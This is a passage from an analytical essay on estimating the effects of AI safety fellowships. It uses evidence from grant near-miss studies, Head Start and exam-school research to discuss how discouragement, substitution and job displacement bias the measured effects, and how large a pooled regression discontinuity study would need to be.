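To check whether small differences in rank could explain these gaps, Bol and colleagues compared other neighboring groups in the ranking, such as the applicants ranked third and fourth below the funding line with those ranked first and second below it. None of these neighboring groups differed significantly in how often they won a Vidi, and the only clear jump came at the funding line.

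The winners' research did not improve along with their funding. Publications, citations and the h-index, which combines the two, rose gradually with rank and did not jump at the funding cutoff. Bol and colleagues think reviewers may have treated the earlier award as a sign of quality. They also allow that the grant may have given winners the time to write a better Vidi proposal.

### How much came from applying less often

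Part of the gap arose because only 40% of the narrow losers applied for a Vidi, compared with 59% of the narrow winners. The losers were no more likely to have left academia or moved abroad, so more of them had apparently decided not to apply.

Narrow losers applied for a Vidi less often than narrow winners, and the published figures imply that this explains between 30% and 50% of the 16-point gap in the share who won one. Among those who applied, 44% of the narrow winners succeeded (26 ÷ 59), compared with 25% of the narrow losers (10 ÷ 40). If the losers had applied as often as the winners but kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won a Vidi, closing 30% of the gap. If the winners had applied as rarely as the losers but kept their own success rate, about 18% of them would have won, closing about half of it. The share of the gap explained by applying less often would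 be smaller if the losers who didn't apply had worse prospects than those who did.

Bol and colleagues' data can't show whether losing discouraged people or winning encouraged them, because the study had no group that had neither won nor lost. If 59% of these researchers would have applied for a Vidi had the Veni never existed, discouragement explains the whole difference in application rates. If only 40% would have applied, rejection had no effect and the grant raised applications by 19 percentage points.

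### Near-misses at the National Institutes of Health

Rejection might also make people better. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) studied junior scientists who applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1990 and 2005 for an R01, a research grant that averaged $1.3 million over five years. It compared 561 people who scored within five points above the funding line with 623 who scored within five points below it. The groups did not differ significantly on any of ten earlier characteristics, including publications and citations.

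A near-miss raised an applicant's chance of disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years by an estimated 12.6 percentage points. Disappearing means never again applying for or holding an NIH grant, so those who disappeared may still have worked in science.

The near-misses who stayed published about as many papers as the narrow winners, although they had received $270,000 less per person from the NIH in the first five years. Of the near-misses' papers from those years, 16.1% were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. An analysis that accounted for applicants whose funding decisions departed from their scores gave a larger difference of 6.1 percentage points, but it was only just statistically significant.

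These two results could roughly cancel out. Suppose that 80 of every 100 narrow winners and 68 of every 100 near-misses stayed, and that each person who stayed wrote ten papers. The winners would have written 800 papers, 106 of them highly cited, and the near-misses 680, 109 of them highly cited. The near-misses' 21% advantage among those who stayed almost disappears when all applicants are counted, assuming that those who left wrote nothing.

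### Whether the weaker scientists had simply left

If rejection drove out weaker scientists, the near-misses who remained would look better even if rejection had improved nobody. Wang and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first compared the winners and near-misses who stayed, and found no significant difference in their records before the decision. They then removed narrow winners from the analysis until the same share of each group remained, choosing those with the most papers and the fewest highly cited ones to raise the winners' average as much as possible. The near-misses still outperformed the remaining winners.

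Wang and colleagues concluded that departures could not explain the whole difference and that applicants probably learned something from failing or became more determined. They looked for a mechanism but did not find one. Near-miss applicants had not gained much from better-known collaborators, new research directions or a move to another institution. They were slightly more likely to turn to fashionable topics, but this did not explain their advantage.

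The removal test works like the Lee bounds described earlier for missing survey answers and depends on the same kind of assumption. It gives a true worst case only if everyone who would stay after losing would also stay after winning. In an invented example of what can happen otherwise, 40 of every 100 applicants go on to do highly cited work whether or not they get the grant.

- Of 100 winners, 60 apply again, regardless of how their work is going. The 60 include 24 highly cited people, or 40%.
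- Of 100 losers, 50 apply again, mostly people encouraged by a recent success. The 50 include 35 highly cited people, or 70%.

Removing 10 of the less successful winners raises the share of winners who are highly cited to 24 out of 50, or 48%. The losers still look far better, even though rejection has not changed anyone's work. The test fails because 35 highly cited people apply again after losing, compared with only 24 after winning.

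### A replication with six funders

*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025) repeated both the Dutch and the American analyses with almost 110,000 applications to 14 programs from six funders in Canada, Austria, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom.

Among people near the funding line who applied again five years later, those who had first been turned down had attracted more citations in the meantime than those who had been funded. But the difference disappeared when Traag and colleagues counted everyone near the line, including those who never applied again. It was also absent at all six funders among people who reapplied after ten years. Traag and colleagues suggest that rejected scientists tend to apply again only if their work is going well.

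In the published peer reviews of *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, one reviewer pointed out that a single funder, the Austrian Science Fund, seemed to produce the whole pattern. Another suggested that winners were cited less because many early-career awards require a new line of research, and papers in a new area take time to attract attention. The case that rejection makes people better scientists now looks weak.

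The evidence that rejection makes applicants apply less has held up better. Traag and colleagues estimate that an average applicant had a 36% chance of applying to the same funder again within five years after winning, and a 29% chance after losing. They found no consistent sign that reviewers gave previous winners higher scores, which counts against the idea that prestige explains much of the gap outside the Netherlands. However, they could not follow people from one funder to another, so some applicants who seem discouraged may have applied elsewhere.

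The replication also shows how misleading a simple comparison of winners and losers can be. Across all applicants, 26% of early-career winners later won another grant from the same funder, compared with 15% of losers. Near the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%. Traag and colleagues estimate that winning raised the chance of a later grant by about 3 percentage points, so roughly three-quarters of the 11-point gap was selection bias. They also calculate a probability of about 9% that winning had no effect or did harm near the line.

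The effect may depend on how a funder treats the people it turns down. At the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, 50% of narrow losers later won a grant, compared with 38% of narrow winners, though chance could explain the difference. That funder gives bridge grants to some highly ranked applicants it couldn't fund, and Traag and colleagues think this may be one reason losing did so little damage there. In Luxembourg, 14% of narrow losers later won a grant, compared with 46% of narrow winners.

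*Science Utopia?* (2026) used language models to simulate researchers competing for grants. All the simulated applicants near the funding line applied again, and narrow winners received no more later funding than narrow losers. This is what we would expect if dropping out caused most of the gap in later funding between real winners and losers. But the estimate was imprecise, and simulated researchers who never quit can't show how real ones respond to rejection.

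### How much an award adds to research output

Awards seem to change later funding more than research. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) followed 814 people who reached the last stage of selection for early-career awards from Britain's Medical Research Council. After adjusting for differences at the time of application, it found that winners received more research income in later years but did not publish more papers. They were not more highly cited overall either, though women who won were more highly cited than women who lost.

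The comparison left out 45 rejected applicants who had won an early-career award from another funder. They made up a tenth of the rejected group and were probably among its strongest members. Leaving them out while keeping every winner probably made the award look more useful than it was. An evaluator of AI safety fellowships should keep rejected applicants in the comparison even if they joined a rival program.

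The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren found that an NIH research grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over five years, an increase of about 7%. They explained the small effect by competition among funders, since a scientist who narrowly loses an NIH grant is usually good enough to find money elsewhere and do the research anyway. If they are right, the study measures the effect of winning one particular grant, which may be far smaller than the effect of the money itself.

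The NIH's postdoctoral fellowships are more like AI safety fellowships than its research grants are, because they support people who are still in training. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, used applications from 1980 to 2000 and again found a gain of about one publication in five years. This was a 20% increase, which implies that these younger researchers would otherwise have published about five papers, compared with about 14 for research grant applicants. An ordinary regression and the analysis at the cutoff gave similar estimates, so selection bias seems to have been small for this outcome.

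*The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* examined people who applied between 1996 and 2008. A fellowship raised the chance of later winning an NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and the chance of winning an R01 by 4.6 to 6.1 points. These effects may be a better guide to what an AI safety fellowship could achieve than the 43-point effect of Teach For America, which gave its participants jobs in the field. They too could partly reflect discouragement among rejected applicants.

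### The same gap from two different fellowships

Two invented fellowships each admit 30 people and turn away 60 near-misses. Without the fellowship, 50% of the people in each group would enter AI safety. One fellowship helps the people it admits and doesn't harm those it rejects, while the other does nothing for its fellows and its rejections drive some near-misses away from the field.

| | Helps its fellows | Discourages near-misses |
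|---|---|---|
| Would enter the field without the fellowship | 50% | 50% |
| Fellows who enter | 60% | 50% |
| Near-misses who enter | 50% | 40% |
| Gap | 10 points | 10 points |
| Change in the number of people entering | +3 | −6 |

A regression discontinuity or a lottery would give the same estimate for both. A larger sample wouldn't distinguish them, because the true gap is 10 points in each case.

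The distinction matters only for some decisions. A funder considering ten more places can use the gap without adjusting it, because each new place turns a rejection into an offer. In either fellowship, ten more places would add one person to the field. A funder deciding whether the fellowship should exist needs to know which of the two kinds it is. If discouragement causes the gap, a better rejection letter might do as much good as more places, at almost no cost.

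If rejection discourages applicants, that is a particular concern for selective programs, because they reject many more people than they admit. If MATS raised the chance of working in the field by 10 percentage points for each of the 126 people it made offers to for summer 2026, it would add about 13 people. A fall of 0.6 percentage points among the other 2,077 applicants would cancel that out. Many of them had little chance of entering the field anyway, so rejection may have kept fewer people out than this suggests. But nobody has measured the effect, and the only evidence from AI safety is anecdotal, such as Lawrence Chan's conversations with a few people who gave up after a rejection.

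The comparison could also understate what the fellowship does for its fellows if applicants who just miss respond to rejection by working harder, as Wang and colleagues believe some scientists did.

### Data that would tell them apart

Programs could start with records of what applicants apply for next. If those who just missed stop applying for AI safety fellowships and jobs soon after a rejection, discouragement is a likely cause. If they keep applying and fail, the fellows probably have an advantage in skills, contacts or reputation. The records need to cover several organizations, because otherwise an applicant who has gone elsewhere will look like one who has quit.

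Researchers could also send applicants a short survey about career plans and recent applications between the decision and the start of the program, which are usually weeks or months apart. Any jump at the cutoff in their answers must come from the decision, since nobody has had any training yet. Mo and Conn did a similar check on new Teach For America teachers and found little difference in beliefs that early.

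Neither method shows what people would have done if they had heard no decision. To estimate that, an evaluator needs people who never applied. A fellowship could look for them among graduates of the same introductory course who met its requirements. But these graduates might be less committed than applicants, so they would enter the field less often and make rejection look harmless. People who started an application and missed the deadline would be a closer match, though they might be less organized than applicants.

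Another useful group is people who were accepted but couldn't attend because of a visa problem or a change in dates. They got the good news without the training. In both invented examples, about 50% of them would enter the field. This would match the near-misses' rate in the example where the fellowship helps its fellows, and the fellows' rate in the example where it discourages near-misses. This assumes that an offer by itself changes nothing. Visa problems can also make it harder to get a job later. Each cohort would include only a handful of such people, so several programs would have to combine their records.

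### Rejection letters as a remedy and a test

Bol and colleagues suggested that funders tell unsuccessful applicants how close they came, so that near-winners don't conclude another attempt is hopeless. The 2026 essay on AI safety rejection letters makes a similar proposal. Its author collected letters from more than 20 organizations and found that almost all of them advised people to reapply, whatever the reason for rejection. Nearly half recommended BlueDot Impact, which is little use to someone who has already taken its courses.

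The author wants letters to direct people to a program that suits their level of preparation and their track, such as technical research or policy. Other proposals include referring near-misses directly to another organization, a shared database of applicants, and an event where the best rejected applicants could meet other programs. The author doubts whether organizations would trust each other's judgments enough for direct referrals, and whether data protection law would allow the database.

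A follow-up post says every program should have at least two rejection letters and supplies templates. The template for near-misses tells them they were among the strongest applicants, explains what the program values and invites them to a hackathon. The one for people who need much more preparation lists places to start and assures them that the decision is not a judgment of their potential. This assurance is kind but does little to help them decide whether to continue. Some people who give up after a rejection may be right to do so, and a letter that encourages everyone to keep trying could waste years of their time.

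No one has tested whether more helpful rejection letters keep people in the field. A program could do so by sending the usual letter to a random half of its rejected applicants and a more helpful one to the rest, which would not affect who gets a place. If 40% of those who got the usual letter applied to another AI safety program, a trial with the 2,077 people who received no offer from MATS could reliably detect a difference in that rate of about 6 percentage points. A trial with only the 63 people on the waitlist would need a difference of about 35 points, so testing letters to near-misses would require many cohorts or several programs.

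Such a trial would measure only the discouragement that a letter can prevent. If both letters led to the same results, rejection might be harmless, or it might hurt so much that the wording makes no difference. A program also comparing its fellows with near-misses should record which letter each person received, because a letter that reduces discouragement will raise the near-misses' outcomes and shrink the gap between the two groups.

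## Head Start: when rejected applicants find another program

Applicants who give up after a rejection make a program look more effective than it is, while those who find similar training elsewhere make it look less effective. The best-studied case of such substitution is Head Start, which offers free preschool to poor children in the United States. By 2013 it enrolled about 900,000 three- and four-year-olds a year and cost $7.6 billion.

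In the fall of 2002, the Head Start Impact Study used lotteries to decide which of more than 4,000 applicants would get a place. Children who won a place scored higher on tests in the first year, but by the third year the two groups' scores were almost the same. Many scholars and policymakers concluded that Head Start was ineffective. Kline and Walters reanalyzed the data in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes* (2016) to account for what the rejected children had done instead.

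### A third of the children came from other preschools

The table shows where the children were in the first year.

| | Offered a place | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Head Start | 82.2% | 13.6% |
| Another preschool | 8.3% | 31.5% |
| At home | 9.5% | 55.0% |

Some children who were refused a place got into Head Start anyway, probably at centers outside the study. An offer of a place raised Head Start attendance by about 69 percentage points. It lowered attendance at other preschools by 23 points and the share of children staying home by 46. So about 34% of the children who attended Head Start because of an offer would otherwise have gone to another preschool.

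An offer raised test scores by an average of 0.17 standard deviations. Allowing for the children whose attendance didn't depend on the offer, Kline and Walters put the effect of attending at 0.25. This compares Head Start with whatever each child would otherwise have done, so it is an average of two effects:

0.25 = 0.34 × effect compared with other preschools + 0.66 × effect compared with staying at home

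If the other preschools were exactly as good as Head Start, Head Start's effect compared with staying at home would be 0.25 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.38. Kline and Walters did not assume this, and estimated a gain of 0.37 compared with home (95% confidence interval about 0.20 to 0.54) and a loss of 0.09 compared with other preschools (about −0.39 to 0.21). Head Start was clearly better than staying at home, but it could have been somewhat better or worse than the other preschools.

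The lottery alone could not separate the two effects, because families chose their own alternatives. Kline and Walters separated them by using differences among kinds of families and centers in the proportions of children that offers drew from home and from other preschools. Their method assumes that the unrecorded traits behind families' choices are related to test scores in the same way in every group. They tested this assumption and found no evidence against it. A simpler comparison across groups supports the same conclusion. Head Start's effect was about 0.03 standard deviations smaller for each extra 10 percentage points of children who would otherwise have attended another preschool.

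More of the refused three-year-olds were in other programs by the second year, when 49% were in Head Start, many because their families had reapplied, 38% were in another preschool, and only 13% were still at home. The gap in scores between the offered and refused three-year-olds fell from 0.19 to 0.09 standard deviations, but the estimated effect of attending Head Start barely changed, from 0.28 to 0.25. Much of the apparent fading in that group may have been the refused children catching up. This can't explain the results for four-year-olds, whose gap also disappeared in the second year, when they were old enough for kindergarten.

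### How substitution shrinks the gap

Suppose a fellowship raises its fellows' chance of entering the field from 40% to 60%, and that its near-misses would also have a 40% chance without any training. If none of them trains elsewhere, the gap is 20 percentage points. If half join an equally good program, 60% of that half and 40% of the rest enter the field, or 50% overall, and the gap is 10 points. In general:

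gap = effect of this program − (share of near-misses who join another program × effect of that program)

If 80% of the near-misses join an equally good program, the gap falls to 4 points. A funder might then conclude that fellowships hardly matter, even though each one raises a person's chances by 20 points.

Heckman, Hohmann and colleagues (2000) warned against this mistake in *Substitution and Dropout Bias in Social Experiments*, after studying an experiment with classroom job training. Many people who were refused a place found training elsewhere, and many who got one dropped out. Heckman and colleagues pointed out that a program may be no better than its close substitutes even if they all provide training that works.

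Dropping the near-misses who trained elsewhere would repeat the kind of error made in the study of Medical Research Council awards, which left out rejected applicants who had won other awards. Suppose training at either program raises the chance of entering the field by 20 percentage points, and 60% of accepted applicants enter it. Half the near-misses join another program and would have had a 50% chance without it, while the other half have a 30% chance. Dropping the first half leaves near-misses with a 30% success rate, 30 points below accepted applicants. Keeping everyone gives a gap of 10 points. Head Start shows a mild version of this problem. Before the program began, children who went on to other preschools scored about 0.1 standard deviations higher than those who went to Head Start.

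### When the alternative is better

If the rival program is better, the gap can even be negative. For example, in *Choice and Consequence*, Angrist, Pathak and Zárate (2019) compared applicants just above and just below the admission cutoffs at Chicago's exam schools, nine selective public high schools that admit students by score. They found that attending an exam school lowered math scores.

The results depended on where students would otherwise have gone. About a quarter of the students whose attendance depended on an offer would have gone to a charter school, a publicly funded school that runs independently. More than half of those would have attended the Noble Network, a group of charter schools that raised math scores by about 0.34 to 0.41 standard deviations per year. The effect was similar at more and less selective schools, and for students who did and did not benefit from the lower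 cutoffs for poorer neighborhoods. This is evidence against the popular explanation that students from those neighborhoods were struggling in schools that were too hard for them.

Among applicants who had also applied to Noble or to a magnet school (a specialized public school), an exam school offer increased time at an exam school by 0.94 years and reduced time at Noble by 0.20 years. Each year at Noble raises scores on the main college-entrance math test by about 0.36 standard deviations, so the lost time would lower them by 0.07 standard deviations. The offer lowered scores on that test by about 0.11 standard deviations in total, so the lost time at Noble accounts for roughly two-thirds of the drop. Once Angrist and colleagues allowed for this, the remaining effect of exam schools was not significantly different from zero.

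Researchers could measure Noble's effect separately because Noble also admitted students by lottery. Two AI safety fellowships with overlapping applicants could allow a similar analysis if both kept their applicants' scores and let a researcher link their records. The researcher could then use near-misses at each fellowship to estimate what the other contributes. Without the second set of records, an evaluator who found no gap between accepted and rejected applicants could not tell whether the fellowship was ineffective or whether the rejected applicants had benefited just as much from the other one.

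### Substitution also changes the cost

Kline and Walters estimated that a Head Start place would raise a child's lifetime earnings by about $5,500 after tax. The government pays $8,000 for the place but gets about $3,000 back in tax on the higher earnings. On those figures, each dollar of net cost produces $1.10 of benefit.

That calculation includes the effect of substitution on the benefit but not on the cost. A third of the children would otherwise have attended another preschool, and public money pays for most of those places. If each place costs the government $6,000, the government saves an average of about $2,000 for every child who joins Head Start. The net cost per child then falls from $5,000 to $3,000, and the benefit per dollar rises to $1.84. If each place costs $4,000, the benefit per dollar is $1.50.

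These ratios are less certain than the test results, because nobody had measured the children's earnings. Kline and Walters assumed that a gain of one standard deviation in first-year scores raises earnings by 10%, which is at the low end of estimates from other studies. With a saving of $6,000 per place, Head Start would break even if the true figure were about 7%. Kline and Walters also had to assume that gains in earnings last even if gains in test scores fade, as a class-size experiment in Tennessee suggests.

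The government saves money only if the vacated place stays empty. If the other preschool has a waiting list, a second child takes the place and the government saves nothing. But if the second child would otherwise have stayed at home, that child also benefits. Kline and Walters estimate that Head Start then produces $2.19 per dollar, or $2.39 if the second child gains as much as a child who moves from home to Head Start.

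### Three decisions, three numbers

The same reasoning applies to the fellowship with a 10-point gap. Suppose it has 30 places, half the people it turns away join an equally good fellowship, and training raises everyone's chances by 20 points. The table shows how many people each decision adds to or removes from the field.

| Decision | Other fellowships have room | Other fellowships are full |
|---|---|---|
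| Add one place | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Close this fellowship | −3 | −6 |
| Close every such fellowship, per 30 places | −6 | −6 |

When other fellowships have room, the observed gap equals the average benefit of admitting one more person. Half the time, that person would have trained elsewhere and gains nothing. Otherwise they gain 20 points, so the average gain is 10. When the other fellowships are full, admitting someone who would have gone elsewhere frees a place there. Perhaps after several people have moved up from one program to another, someone who would have had no training gets some. The extra place then adds 20 points to somebody's chances whether or not the person admitted would have trained elsewhere, although the observed gap is still 10.

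Whether the fellowship should exist depends on how many of its fellows other programs would have room for. The figure of three assumes that half of the fellows would find a place elsewhere, as half of the near-misses do. The strongest fellows would probably find one more easily, but if the other programs are full, they would take places that would otherwise go to other applicants.

A funder deciding whether such fellowships should exist at all needs to know the 20-point effect of training compared with no training. Even with a perfect lottery, an evaluator can't calculate that effect from the gap alone, and also has to know how many near-misses trained elsewhere and how much it helped them. Closing every fellowship would have other effects too. For example, employers might start training more people themselves.

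The cost per additional person varies just as much. Suppose this fellowship costs $50,000 per fellow and the others cost $40,000. A funder that looks only at the gap would put the cost per additional person at $50,000 ÷ 0.1, or $500,000. If the funder also pays for the other fellowships and the vacated places stay empty, it saves an average of $20,000 per fellow, so the cost falls to $30,000 ÷ 0.1, or $300,000. If the other fellowships are full, the cost is $50,000 ÷ 0.2, or $250,000.

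AI safety fellowships turn away many applicants, but a program that admits only people above a fixed standard may still have places left over. Someone who has worked with ML4Good gives the example of a program with room for 25 people that finds only 15 of its 100 applicants good enough. If one of those 15 goes elsewhere, the place stays empty. An evaluator should therefore ask each program whether it replaced the people who declined.

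Kline and Walters also consider what would happen if nearly every child refused by Head Start had another preschool to go to. If those preschools were as good as Head Start, the government could choose between the two on cost alone. A funder could likewise choose on cost alone between two fellowships that compete for the same people and train them equally well.

### How common substitution is in AI safety

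No AI safety program has published the share of its near-misses who train elsewhere, but many people apply more than once. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had applied to MATS before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Returning applicants made up 46% (86) of the 188 ranked people whose application history is known.

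Many three-year-olds refused by Head Start entered it a year later, and a study of an earlier MATS cohort would probably find some of its rejected applicants among later fellows too. The evaluator should keep these people in the rejected group, because moving them to the accepted group would remove some of the most successful applicants who narrowly missed out and make the program look better. If they stay there, the difference in outcomes between the groups measures the value of getting in now rather than later or never, which suits a program like MATS that aims mainly to speed up careers.

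MATS thinks most of the returning applicants' advantage comes from getting through the early stages. But among empirical-track applicants who reached the final stage, mentors ranked 25.9% of those who had applied before, compared with 14.6% of first-timers, even though the two groups had similar average application scores. People who nearly got in may be more likely to try again, or they may have improved in the meantime, possibly at another program. MATS can't tell which of these explains the gap, because the application form didn't ask which cohort people had applied to or what the outcome was.

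Alumni records also show movement between programs. Of 647 people who had attended one of nine fellowships, 139 (21%) had attended at least one other. About 11% did another fellowship afterward, including 7% of MATS alumni and 20% of ERA Cambridge alumni. These figures leave out people who were never accepted anywhere, so they can't show how often rejected applicants find another program. If the first fellowship helped fellows get into the second, that further training is part of the first fellowship's effect, and an evaluator should not adjust for it.

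Applying to several programs at once is also easy. One applicant described applying to seven. MATS gave this person a work test but no offer, while Astra, ERA and the part-time program SPAR all made offers. Astra accepted the references and coding-test score from the MATS application. The applicant chose Astra, which left ERA with a place to offer someone else. A study of MATS would count this person as a rejected applicant, even though they spent the next few months at a very similar fellowship.

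This applicant may well have come close to getting into MATS, and near-misses are the rejected applicants most likely to get in elsewhere. Comparing fellows only with near-misses therefore reduces selection bias but makes substitution worse. Comparing them with all rejected applicants increases selection bias but reduces substitution, because most of those applicants probably don't find another fellowship. Programs could learn how serious the problem is by asking applicants where else they are applying, then checking a year later where they went.

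Early cohorts may be useful here because applicants had fewer alternatives. If most applicants whom MATS narrowly rejected in 2022 went without training, and most of those in 2025 found another fellowship, the gap between accepted and rejected applicants should be smaller in 2025. The job market and the fellowship also changed over those years, so this would be weaker evidence than Kline and Walters had from comparing children in the same year.

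### Ten jobs and three kinds of candidate

Competition for jobs causes the opposite error. Suppose employers have ten junior research posts, and the candidates are ten fellows, ten near-misses and a group of people who applied to no fellowship. Without the fellowship, employers would hire three fellows, three near-misses and four of the others. The fellowship raises the number of fellows hired from three to six, but other candidates may miss out on a post.

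| | Fellows hired | Near-misses hired | Others hired | Gap | Added to the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fellowship | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 points | 0 |
| Fellows replace near-misses | 6 | 0 | 4 | 60 points | 0 |
| Fellows replace others | 6 | 3 | 1 | 30 points | 0 |
| Employers create three posts | 6 | 3 | 4 | 30 points | 3 |

When fellows take jobs that near-misses would otherwise have had, the gap between the two groups is twice the fellowship's effect on its fellows, as in the earlier example with 40 jobs, because the comparison counts each job as a gain for one group and a loss for the other. If the fellows instead take jobs from other candidates, the comparison correctly measures the effect on the fellows but still doesn't measure the size of the field, because the result would be the same if employers had created three new posts.

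Admitting people by lottery would not prevent displacement, because one group's success could still affect the other's chances. An evaluator could look for displacement by admitting more people in some job markets than in others and checking whether those not admitted did worse where more people were admitted. But AI safety organizations often recruit internationally, so there may be too few separate markets to compare.

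The number of posts employers can add probably depends on the kind of work. Żurek's review suggests that the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. If junior researchers are less scarce, a fellow who gets a junior post may often be getting it instead of someone almost as good. That person might still find another job in AI safety, in which case the field would still grow.

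Some fellows also create jobs. Marius Hobbhahn told MATS that Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, would not exist without the fellowship. If that is right, MATS helped create every job at Apollo, including any held by near-misses. Hiring near-misses into those jobs would shrink the gap between them and the fellows, even though MATS had helped both groups.

Employers' records would help show which case is closest to the truth. Thomas-Walters suggests looking at how long vacancies stay open, how often employers advertise them again, how many people apply for each and why searches fail. If an organization quickly fills a junior post from 50 qualified applicants, training a 51st is unlikely to add anyone to the field. Training a research manager probably does add someone if the organization has searched for one for a year without success.

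## A pooled study of AI safety programs: design and sample size

Kline and Walters had data on more than 4,000 children, whereas an AI safety fellowship often admits 12 to 60 people at a time. A cohort that small is not enough to detect an effect of realistic size, so Thomas-Walters proposed in 2026 that several programs combine their old application records.

Each program would provide the scores it gave past applicants. Thomas-Walters says all the programs keep these scores in Airtable, an online database. Researchers would then look up the admitted applicants and the near-misses on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings. The main outcome would be full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, and the second would be publications. By December 2026, researchers could measure the main outcome for any cohort chosen before June 2025.

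The researchers should record the job each person held on the 18-month date, which LinkedIn usually shows, rather than their current job. Otherwise the study would measure each cohort after a different length of time. They also need a rule for unclear cases, such as doctoral students, people on short grants, and engineers who work only partly on safety. If many near-misses are in another fellowship at 18 months, counting fellowships as jobs could change the result by hiding a real delay in their careers.

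### How many people the study needs

The simplest analysis compares the share of admitted applicants who work in the field, p₁, with the share of near-misses who do, p₂. The number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of passing that threshold if the effect is real. The term in square brackets measures the variation due to chance, which is largest when about half the people in each group enter the field. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

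If both shares are near 50%, the minimum detectable effect is about 1.98 ÷ √n:

| People in each group | Roughly the size of | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | One LASR Labs cohort | 51 points |
| 30 | One ARENA cohort | 36 points |
| 120 | One recent MATS cohort | 18 points |
| 500 | Many cohorts combined | 9 points |

A study of a single small cohort, as in the first row, could detect a program's effect only if the program raised the share in the field from 50% to 101%, which is impossible. The formula is only approximate for effects this large, but a study that small would still miss all but very large effects. Detecting a 10-point effect takes about 390 people in each group, and detecting a 7-point effect, similar to that of the NIH's postdoctoral fellowships on later research awards, takes about 800.

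Adding more rejected applicants has a limited benefit. With 30 admitted applicants, increasing the number of near-misses from 30 to 120 reduces the minimum detectable effect from 36 points to 29, and no number of near-misses would bring it below about 26. The extra near-misses also rank lower, which increases selection bias.

### Why a discontinuity analysis needs more people

The table applies to a lottery, or to a near-miss comparison that ignores differences in score. A regression discontinuity also has to estimate how outcomes rise with the score. This is difficult because everyone admitted has a high score and everyone rejected has a lower one, so the analysis struggles to separate the effect of admission from the effect of whatever the score measures. If ρ is the correlation between admission and the score, the sample has to be larger than a lottery's by this factor:

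1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

*Selection Bias in Evaluating Treatment Effects* (Goldberger, 1972) works this out for a program that splits normally distributed scores at the average. ρ² is then 2 ÷ π, or 0.64, so 36% of the variation in who gets in is separate from the score. Goldberger concluded that a study of 100 people assigned at random is as good as a study of 275 assigned by score. If scores are evenly spread instead, ρ² is 0.75 and the study assigned by score needs four times as many people as the random one. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (Schochet, 2008) found that discontinuity studies in education typically need three to four times as many people as randomized ones.

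The minimum detectable effect grows with the square root of the sample-size factor. With 120 people in each group, it rises from 18 points to 30 (18 × √2.75) if scores are normally distributed, and to 36 (18 × √4) if they are evenly spread. A discontinuity study with 120 people in each group may therefore be no more informative than a lottery with 30 in each.

With the same total number of applicants, a cutoff that admits the top 10% gives a less precise estimate than one that admits half. The factor for a 10% cutoff in Schochet's table is only 1.52, but it compares the cutoff with a lottery that also admits 10%, and such a lottery is itself imprecise because one of its groups is small.

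These factors apply when outcomes follow a straight line across the whole range of scores. Researchers who doubt this use only applicants near the cutoff, which reduces the sample. Deke and Dragoset (2012), in *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education*, used data from four published studies and found that researchers would need 9 to 17 times as many students or schools as in a randomized trial, mainly for this reason. At a factor of 9, the minimum detectable effect with 120 people in each group would be 54 points.

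Many published studies are too small. *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (2021) checked 64 analyses in political science and found that only 22% had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. For an outcome that half of people achieve, an effect of that size is 10 percentage points. The total number of applicants can also be misleading. At MATS, for example, mentors ranked fewer than a tenth of the applicants for summer 2026. *Small Study Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2022) proposes a measure of study size that accounts for how many people score near the cutoff.

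If each cohort supplies 15 people on each side of its cutoff, detecting a 10-point effect with a simple comparison would take about 27 cohorts, or three from each of nine programs. If the required sample is four times as large, it would take about 105 cohorts, which is probably more than the field can supply.

The simple comparison is therefore the better main analysis, despite its slight bias. In the earlier invented fellowship, ignoring the slope overstated the effect by 2 points. With 400 people in each group, the standard error would be about 3.5 points, so the typical error from bias and chance together would be about 4. Estimating the slope would remove the bias but double the standard error to 7. The simple comparison is more accurate unless the bias is larger than about 6 points. Researchers should still report the discontinuity estimate as a check, and adjust for earlier publications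 and jobs.

Future cohorts could avoid much of this problem with a tie-breaker design, in which a program admits the clearly strongest applicants, rejects the clearly weakest and draws lots for the rest. Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, calculated that if scores are evenly spread and the program admits half its applicants, drawing lots for the middle third gives the same precision as a discontinuity study with 63% more people. For a program that admits far fewer, they found that a lottery among people in the second-highest tenth of scores reduced the variance of the main estimate to about 60% of that in a discontinuity study of the same size.

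### Combining programs with different scores

Programs score applicants on different scales, so researchers convert the scores to a common scale before pooling them. They subtract each program's cutoff from its applicants' scores, which puts every cutoff at zero, and then divide by the standard deviation of that program's scores. In a program with a cutoff of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, a score of 72 becomes +0.2. In a program with a cutoff of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a score of 3.1 becomes −0.2.

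Even after this, researchers should compare people within each cohort before averaging across cohorts. Suppose two programs have no effect. A bootcamp has 10 admitted applicants and 40 near-misses, and 30% of each group enter the field. A fellowship has 40 admitted applicants and 10 near-misses, and 60% of each group enter the field. Across both programs, 54% of admitted applicants and 36% of near-misses enter the field. This 18-point gap comes entirely from the different mix of programs in each group.

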